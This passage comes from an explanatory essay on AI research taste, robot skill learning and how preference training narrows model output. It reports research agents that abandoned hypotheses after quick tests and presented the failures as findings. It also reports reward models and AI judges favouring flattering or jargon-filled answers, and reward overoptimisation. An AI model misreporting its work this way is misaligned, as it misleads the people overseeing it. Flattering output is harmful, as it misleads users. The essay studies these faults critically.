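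This looks a lot like an experienced researcher's hunch, and the model acquired it much as a researcher would, by seeing the results of many earlier attempts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) proposes a general way to collect such lessons. The method takes a point in a long task where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) could have gone in either of two directions, follows both to the end, and counts a judge as right if it picks the one with the better outcome. Following both to the end matters because the difference can take time to appear. For example, hasty code and clean code may pass the same tests today and differ only when somebody has to change them.

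However, the method needs a measure of the outcome, so it can teach a model which of two approaches will score higher but not whether the score is worth raising. Predictability also doesn't in itself make an experiment better, since a researcher has little reason to run one if she already knows the result.

Kanke tested forecasting and choice with six models from the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. The agents ranked each set of five and gave each experiment a probability of passing a threshold they had set themselves. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

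The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Using only the success rate on the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts were more accurate than that base rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, given just the paper and the plans, did about as well as the agent that had read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments.

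The agents' choices were less impressive. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the whole list in roughly the order they had written it. Their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so they may have preferred experiments that were likely to succeed over more informative ones. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and AI models made all the judgments of quality.

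### Choosing what to work on

The AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the agents' 415 proposed experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of the same argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

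In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with what scientists went on to do. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. Then they measured how much of each 2026 paper's idea, including its problem, motivation and approach, also appeared in a proposal. This overlap was 18% of the overlap between 2026 papers. The proposals matched the papers' problems far more often than their approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals increased the overlap only a little.

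Matching other scientists' ideas is a doubtful measure of taste, though. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Scientists' choices also depend on fashion and funding, and an excellent proposal may match nothing because nobody else thought of it.

Zhong and colleagues tested this objection. Eleven experienced reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall, and the proposals averaged 39. The gap was largest for expected success, where the papers scored 71 and the proposals 50. On that measure, proposals that matched a human paper scored 54, and those that matched none scored 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

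This evidence is reasonable but not strong. The reviewers recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding largely failed. Researchers mostly write up ideas that worked, which gives published papers an advantage in expected success. The scores for expected success were also experts' guesses about untried ideas, and such guesses had proved very unreliable in the study of execution. Five of the six models were small, cheap or more than a year old. One of the cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outscored the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though on only 16 proposals.

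A model may also have consistent preferences of its own. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asked eight models which direction to pursue after a given piece of research and compared their answers with what the research's authors had recommended. Some answers were noise, since they changed with the order of the options. But the models also repeatedly preferred directions the authors had not recommended, even when the order changed. In the terms used for the magazine editor, this is personal liking. We can't know whether the models or the authors chose better until somebody follows both directions.

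### Judgement in the middle of a project

A researcher who already has a question still needs taste to decide how much evidence is enough and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers to answer each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

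The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly went wrong in decisions that nobody had written rules for. They dropped their most promising hypotheses after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their money for model use. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

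The agents had plenty of criticism to learn from. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. Many of the faults that human experts later found were already in these reviews, but mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiment, which recalls Ryle's chess player and his maxims. The overlap between the AI reviews and the experts' findings suggests that the AI reviewers could serve as a reward model. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as discerning.

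Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question their own way. But their criticisms were specific, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. If those models still do the engineering well but give up on good hypotheses too early, that would be much stronger evidence that practice at well-defined tasks doesn't produce this kind of judgement.

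The laboratories that build these systems say they have not handed over such decisions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that people "still set our research priorities" and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". Its agents were doing about three days of work for every day of human work, but a researcher had needed to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories, which Kanke cites, likewise found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

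These statements describe what the laboratories delegate, which may be less than what their models could do. Companies also have good reason to assure the public that people remain in charge. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but that is weak evidence because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. Better evidence would be how often researchers follow an agent's advice about what to try next, and how those projects turn out compared with the ones researchers chose themselves.

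## Teaching robots physical skill from demonstration and correction

Physical skill is much easier to test than taste. Anyone can see within minutes whether a robot has folded a shirt, but it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Physical skill is also the knowledge people most often fail to put into words. Dreyfus thought a machine would need something like a human body to generalise as people do. Collins was less pessimistic, since he thought science could in principle explain somatic knowledge. Robot builders have mostly worked without such an explanation, by recording people performing a task and training a model to reproduce the movements.

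### What a recording leaves out

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each recording in a typical training set contains images, a sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal.

One way to make such a recording is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with a surgical robot. The operator sat at a console wearing a virtual reality headset and moved two hand controls. A computer saved the camera images and the positions and angles of the instruments thirty times a second. A model can copy these movements directly because the robot itself made them.

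The recordings contain no measurements of force or touch. They include the position the operator asked for and the position the instrument reached, and a difference between the two may indicate that something was in the way. That is a poor substitute for feeling the tissue, but operators at a console often feel little of what the instruments touch. They work mostly by eye, and a model with cameras has a fair chance of learning to do the same.

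People can also demonstrate with their own hands, holding a pair of grippers like the robot's or wearing gloves that track their fingers. This lets them work more naturally, but the device doesn't record what they feel unless it has sensors for it. Ordinary video is far more plentiful, but it doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing or what hidden fingers are doing. The robotics company LiberAI (2026) reports that training on 10,000 hours of glove recordings worked better than training on 2 million hours of web video, though its best model used both. The company makes the glove, so it has an interest in this result.

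None of these methods records the reason for a movement, so a model may copy a cook's habit of tapping the pan as faithfully as it copies the pouring, unless it is also trained on demonstrations by cooks who don't tap the pan.

Recordings also tend to omit mistakes, because people usually keep only the attempts that went well. *Failing Forward* (2026) notes that models trained mainly on successes often can't recover from an unexpected situation. Engineers can deal with this by recording recoveries on purpose.

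### A surgical robot that corrects itself

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, taught a robot part of a gallbladder removal this way. The surgeon has to close off two tubes, usually a duct and an artery, with three clips each and then cut them. The researchers divided this into 17 steps and recorded about 18,000 short demonstrations, totaling 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to correct the mistake.

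Every three seconds, the system's planner uses the latest camera images to produce an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The researchers fine-tuned the planner on verbal corrections given while the robot was running, which applies DAgger to the instructions instead of the movements. The instructions are useful only because the second model has learned from demonstrations how to carry them out. Someone who had never used the controls could understand "closer to me" and still tear the tissue.

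The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows some of these corrections. In one, the robot was about to clip both tubes together, and the planner redirected it to one of them. So copying smooth performances would probably not have been enough. Kim and colleagues also found that separating planning from movement control improved recovery.

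According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner chose the right correction out of 18 types only 70% of the time. The robot presumably succeeded anyway because a wrong correction rarely made the procedure fail and the planner could issue a new one three seconds later.

Eight successes in eight attempts still leave the robot's true success rate uncertain. A robot that succeeded on only 69% of gallbladders would have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. But even a 69% success rate over 17 steps requires about 98% success on each step, so the robot must have been quite reliable on individual steps.

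The conditions were also favourable. The tissue was outside the body, so there was no breathing and no real bleeding, although the project page shows the robot working well with red dye in place of blood. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

It is unclear whose skill the robot learned, because Hansen and colleagues explain that the two demonstrators were research assistants trained by a surgical resident, not surgeons. To save tissue, the demonstrators went through the motions of clipping and cutting many times before actually doing it. The researchers excluded about a tenth of the gallbladders because of unusual anatomy, and exposed the two tubes before recording began. Much of a surgeon's judgement goes into exposing the tubes and handling unusual anatomy, where it can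 be hard to tell which tube is which. The experiment shows that a robot can learn the hand movements for one stage of an operation after people have made the harder decisions.

There has been some progress in living bodies on aiming the surgical camera, where a mistake is much easier to correct than a badly placed cut. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that learned from experts how to give the surgeon a good view, and did so throughout complete operations. The view was better than with a human assistant, and the workload felt lower.

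### What practice adds to imitation

A robot that only imitates will usually be no faster or more reliable than the people it learned from. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, tried to get past this limit by adding practice. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and their method goes like this:

1. They train a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
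2. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over when things go wrong.
3. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
4. The training program uses these predictions to label each movement as good or bad, and retrains the main model on all the data with the labels included. When the robot works, it gets the "good" label as part of its input.

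Roughly, the program scores a stretch of movement as

steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

Suppose the robot seems to have 100 steps left and takes 10. If it then seems to have 80 left, the score is 10, because it is 10 steps further along than expected. If it seems to have 95 left, the score is −5. The program labels each movement good or bad by comparing its score with a threshold for the task. It always labels the expert's corrections as good, which assumes that experts correct well. Failed attempts are useful too, because the model learns from them which movements go with the bad label.

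Practice and correction more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour and roughly halved its failures, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. The gains were similar for folding varied laundry. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Most failures in box assembly came from running out of time. The company also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

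Two of the experiments used practice without human corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of items it folded per hour by 50%. In the other, a stricter test, the T-shirt's collar had to face up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the demonstration-trained model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It had no new demonstrations to copy, so the improvement must have come from practice alone.

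The effect of the corrections is harder to isolate because each round on the box task combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an expert could intervene. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly help with large mistakes. An expert who takes over interrupts the robot, doesn't correct equally well every time, and can do little to make the robot faster. The mathematical case for DAgger assumes a more consistent teacher.

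*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar comparison on four other tasks, with only 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. After learning by imitation, the robot continued with reinforcement learning, using feedback from a model that predicts the results of its actions.

| Success on a real robot (%) | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0 | 68.0 |
| Duck | 95.0 | 100.0 |
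| Push-T | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| Cup | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | 43.4 | 75.1 |

Imitation was nearly enough for one task but far from enough for the other three. An older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, averaged 61.4% on the same tasks. But *LM-X* (2026) tested π0.5 on seven other tasks across four kinds of robot, where it averaged only 36.4%, while the paper's model reached 73.5%. All the models had received demonstrations of each task. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of general skill unless we also know the task, the robot and the amount of practice.

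All this practice depended on someone who could tell success from failure. "Collar up" is an easy standard to write down and check. But if a clothes shop owner wanted her shirts to look inviting on the shelf, the robot would need her to judge thousands of folded shirts, or a reward model trained on her judgements.

### Teaching hands with words

If bodily skills are hard to put into words, a language model should be of limited help to a person learning one. A randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, bears on this. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks, to complete a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and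 the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Before the trial, the researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without them.

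People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the steps. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is compatible with a useful improvement, no effect or some harm. Newer models might do better.

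Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey laboratory technique better than text does. That is plausible and fits what robot builders have found, but the trial didn't test it, because both groups had videos as well as text. The participants also had to work out a procedure, so they could fail because of bad planning or poor technique.

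The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 68.8% of those with language models. A learner who can watch videos, try repeatedly and see whether the cells survive apparently needs less personal teaching than experts had assumed. Like the instruction sheet for sexing chicks, this incidental finding suggests that experts sometimes overestimate how much of their skill can only be taught in person.

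### New objects, places and robots

A skilled person can usually cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, but early robots often failed when someone moved an object a few centimetres. Robots have improved since then, partly by learning from text and pictures on the web. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test of RT-2, a Google model from 2023. Researchers told the robot to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift, whose photograph was on the counter, and it did, although she had never appeared in its robot data. The robot transferred recognition more than physical skill, because pushing a can towards one photograph takes much the same movement as pushing it towards another.

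Newer systems can sometimes change the movement too. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports on GEN-1.5, a model by the company Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with objects the robot had never been shown how to use for this task. Given a banana, the robot turned it sideways and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and then emptied them into the bowl.

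GEN-1.5 can also attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds with hand-held grippers, without further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. That seems right, since a few seconds of watching is too little to learn how to grip and lift. The demonstration indicates which of its existing skills the robot should use, much as a little fine-tuning may have brought out authors' voices that a language model had already stored. The company had collected more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, when its previous model raised average success on some simple tasks from 64% to 99%. A few examples chosen by the company don't show how often any of this works.

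Skills can also move between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a company experiment in which a newer model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones. It had already used the industrial arms for other tasks, so only the combination was new. The model still had to adapt its movements, because those that work for one pair of arms don't simply carry over to another.

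LiberAI's test gives a better idea of the limits. A language model proposed 60 tasks, and the robot attempted each one ten times without training on demonstrations of it. It succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking up and placing objects, 34.0% of attempts at other kinds of handling, and 10.5% of attempts at the hardest tasks, many of which were long. Length alone could explain much of the drop. If a task had five actions that each succeeded 63.5% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 10% of the time (0.635⁵). By that arithmetic, a robot needs very reliable basic movements, or a good way of recovering from mistakes, before it can do long jobs in new places.

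For now, robots usually need further training on a specific job to do it dependably. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets companies upload their own data and fine-tune the latest models for their robots. It says that general models greatly reduce the data each new use requires, but doesn't claim that they eliminate the need for it.

It is no longer plausible that bodily skill as such is beyond robots. They have learned to fold, pour, clip and assemble from people who never had to explain how they did it, and practice has made some of them faster than imitation alone could. The best results come from tasks where cameras show most of what matters, the robot can fail hundreds of times without much harm or expense, and people can recognise success. Drilling a tooth, where a dentist may stop because the tooth feels different, meets none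 of these conditions well. Dreyfus could also point out that these robots do have bodies, although their bodies are unlike human ones, with two-fingered grippers and often no sense of touch, and the robots have none of the needs he thought skill depended on.

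## What is lost when a model is optimised for human preferences

A reward model that predicts an editor's choices only describes her taste. Developers then use it to train a language model to write whatever scores highly, and this step can go wrong even if the predictions are good. For example, if a reward model correctly predicts that 55% of readers prefer one kind of story to another, a language model trained on its scores may write the first kind nearly every time.

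### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

In RLHF, a number β sets the balance between high scores and the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, or base model. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Training tries to maximise the average of

reward − (1/β) × ln(new probability / base probability)

At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

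new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 55% of raters would choose the higher-scoring story. If β is 10, the odds in its favour become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model writes it 88% of the time. If β is 30, the odds become exp(6), and the model writes it 99.75% of the time, even though still only about 55% of raters would choose it.

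This optimum assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. In practice, training stops before reaching the optimum, and changing the probability of one response also changes those of others, so the figures are only a rough guide.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the formula to show that when raters disagree, training raises the odds of their preferring one response to the power β, because a Bradley-Terry score difference is the logarithm of those odds. If 80% of raters prefer one of two equally likely responses, the odds are 4 to 1, and a β of 10 raises them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. According to the paper, developers typically use penalties that correspond to a β between 10 and 100. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum, so it has the same problem.

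Whether a model should always write the story most raters prefer depends on why the raters disagreed. It should if they all share one taste and a fifth of their choices were mistakes, because training has then removed noise. But if a fifth of the raters prefer the other story, training has removed their taste. In the chat data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another in 37% of cases, and much of that may be noise. We can't tell how much from the pooled choices, and even the ranking they produce may be wrong because of hidden context.

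### Raters' liking for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters' choices themselves also favour a narrow range of text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust statements that are easy to read. Raters may therefore show typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text even when its quality is no better.

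To measure how familiar a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model assigns to it, since a base model has learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary writing. They then suppose that

reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

so that a positive α means raters favour typical text. To estimate α, they used a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

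Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

Suppose two endings to a story are equally good, and the base model writes the more familiar one 60% of the time. If αβ is 2, the exponent is 3, so the odds become 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 0.216 to 0.064, and the familiar ending now appears 77% of the time. The drop is larger for rarer endings. One that was a tenth as likely as the most likely ending becomes a thousandth as likely, although no rater thought it worse. The effect matters most where many answers are about equally good, as in fiction.

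The evidence that the bias exists is fairly good, but its size is uncertain. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so part of α may reflect real quality. The estimates also use log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so putting 0.57 into the formula won't show how much a model's output will narrow. The ratings were of ordinary chatbot answers, and expert judges of fiction may have much less of this bias, since the trained readers in the study of fifty authors marked down clichéd prose.

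Other researchers blame the training objective. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective inherently reduces variety, whichever training algorithm is used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to maximising average reward, and the penalty for drifting only opposes that pressure. These accounts are compatible with typicality bias. When β is large, small but consistent differences in reward largely decide what the model writes, and typicality bias would make many of those differences favour familiar text.

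### Where in training variety disappears

Preference training is only one stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage at which a model's answers become less varied. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. On 15 tasks, they had each copy answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

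Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly.

| Change in variety (% of the base model's) | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

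In both versions, most of the loss came from fine-tuning on examples, before any training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the examples. Two other language models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the broader examples brought some variety back. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the number of sources made the difference. A third group of models skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the variety on average.

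For stories, Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of their variety. The base model's 16 responses to a prompt contained nearly seven distinct stories, while the trained models' contained between two and three. Think's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more alike. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Base models are easy to beat because they aren't trained to follow requests. But the models that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all of their variety in stories and won only about half of their comparisons, so variety alone is not a sign of good writing.

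Some of the variety that a model loses consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. In a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained. In a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of what had disappeared there was wrong code. For fiction, separating lost mistakes from other lost variety would take a judge who could tell which of the missing stories were worth keeping.

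Fine-tuning on examples doesn't have to make a model's responses less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured variety by the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. If people split 60:40 between two answers, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model that splits 80:20 is too uniform, with a chance of 0.68, and one that splits 50:50 is slightly too varied, with a chance of 0.50.

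Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started out too uniform, with their answers typically matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After enough training, all four came close to the human level of variety. In a separate test using programmers' solutions to coding problems, some models started out too uniform and others too varied, and fine-tuning moved both kinds towards the human level. The researchers also prove that as a model's predictions approach its target, its variety must approach the target's too.

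The two studies are consistent, since a model fine-tuned on examples tends towards the variety of their source. Survey answers from thousands of people are much more varied than the output of two language models. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on one novelist's books should move a model towards her range, which may be wider or narrower than the model's own. Preference training is different because its optimum is narrower than the raters' tastes, and collecting more choices doesn't widen it.

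### Losing the other side of a disagreement

A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they can, using 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of three language models to favour one side of a disagreement, then tested them on questions left out of the training, including every question about work or family.

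Before fine-tuning, the open model Llama-3.1 followed both of two opposing instructions on 88% of the questions, choosing the detailed plan when told to value certainty and the open itinerary when told to value flexibility. After fine-tuning towards one side, it followed both on only 0.9%, because it chose the answer it had been trained to favour almost regardless of the instruction.

The model might still have been able to identify the answer the other side called for without giving it, or it might have lost that ability. To find out, Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked the model which answer expressed it. The model got this right for both sides on 76% of the questions before training and 11% afterwards. On most of the questions where it failed to follow instructions, it also failed to identify the right answer.

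A little more training on these recognition questions alone brought the model back to over 90% on both recognition and following instructions, and it mostly kept its trained default. This suggests that the main problem was recognition, and that developers can repair it without giving up the default they wanted. It isn't proof, because the recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

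The loss was also much smaller when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing between two options. An AI judge scored how well each answer followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. For instructions to take the side opposed in training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue for the side whose answer it almost never picked, though less well than before. Since the training had used only multiple-choice questions, the 0.9% overstates the model's general loss.

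Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with simulated raters who disagreed. With the strongest optimisation, the model favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions when the raters split 75:25, about the same as when they were unanimous (92%). With a 55:45 split, it did so on 70%. A dissenting quarter of the raters therefore had no visible influence, as the formula for the optimum would suggest. But the researchers created the disagreement by reversing the labels on randomly chosen questions. A real minority would disagree more consistently, and a reward model might learn from the pattern.

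One result doesn't fit the formula. In free writing, the model's default moved further towards the rewarded side as β increased, but its ability to argue the other side depended more on how long it had trained. Some of the most weakly optimised models were the least flexible. The average score for following instructions was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. So lowering β may not preserve a model's flexibility, even if it preserves its default variety.

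All this concerned values, but the same could happen with taste. If a magazine trained a model on its editor's choices, a colleague who liked quieter endings might get poor results from it even after describing what he wanted. This would be easy to test by measuring how well the model predicts the colleague's choices from his description, before and after it is trained on the editor's choices.

### When the score and the work come apart

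The reward model described so far records raters' choices accurately, but a reward model can also reward things that raters didn't want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each of the five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the study compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

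The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people mildly disliked what the reward model favoured. The features differed a good deal, though:

- On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.
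- On lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.
- On flattery, the reward models were about as easily swayed as people. The general language models chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated slight patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Perhaps knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms, and the reward models learned to score answers on the terms instead of the knowledge. All four learned from the same collection of data, so reward models trained on other data may have different faults.

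Optimisation makes such faults worse. If jargon adds only 0.1 to an answer's score and β is 30, fully optimising the model multiplies its odds of giving the jargon-filled version rather than the plain one by exp(3), or about 20.

A reward can also do harm by leaving something out, even if everything it measures is worth having. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system measures only revenue and engagement.

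Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being, for a total of 16. At first, pursuing revenue and engagement improves the site, and the total peaks at 20 when each of the four is 5. But the system measures only revenue and engagement, and it can still raise their sum from 10 to about 14.1, so it continues. If none of the four can go below zero, it ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for variety and well-being. The total is then about 14.1, lower than the 16 it started with.

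Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system fully optimises a fixed measure that omits something people care about, the result can be arbitrarily bad. This holds when what was left out can fall far enough, gains elsewhere can't keep making up for the loss, and every improvement uses up some limited resource.

Short stories meet that last condition reasonably well, since words used for the payoff can't be used for subtext. Selecting among finished stories by written criteria already favoured payoff over voice, and training on those criteria would presumably push further the same way. But there is a limit to how bad a story's voice can get, and the penalty for drifting from the base model stops training well before the maximum. In the website example, stopping halfway would have been ideal. So the theorem is a good reason not to optimise a fixed measure for too long, but it doesn't show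 when to stop.

### Remedies and what they can recover

Some of these losses come from the training method and others from the preference signals. If the same raters made unlimited choices, the reward model reproduced them exactly, and training preserved each majority at its original size, minority preferences would no longer be nearly eliminated. The reward model would also no longer score jargon more highly than the raters' choices justified. But the raters' typicality bias would remain, because they did choose the familiar text. Their choices still wouldn't show how strongly each of them cared, and training still wouldn't reward qualities they had all overlooked.

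Several remedies change the training method. The usual penalty keeps the model close to the base model and also keeps its responses varied. Slocum and colleagues, for example, controlled these two effects separately. When asked for stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained in the ordinary way kept naming the doctor Amelia, while theirs varied the names and relationships more. Making each word choice more random, the usual way to get variety, also varied the stories but filled them with nonsense words. In theory, their method can make the model's responses reflect an 80:20 split among raters in the same proportion, but quality fell before they reached that point, and a compromise worked best.

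Dierking and colleagues instead let developers choose a target distribution, which sets how often each point of view should appear. The result is a compromise between the target and what ordinary RLHF would produce. If RLHF gives a split of 99:1, the target is 50:50, and the two have equal weight, the outcome is √99 to 1, or about 91:9. The minority view is still rare, but it doesn't vanish however much β increases, as long as the penalty for missing the target stays in place. In two preliminary experiments, the method raised the reward on one question of values while moving the model's answers on another closer to the target. Somebody still has to choose the target, which for taste would mean deciding how often a model should write a quiet ending.

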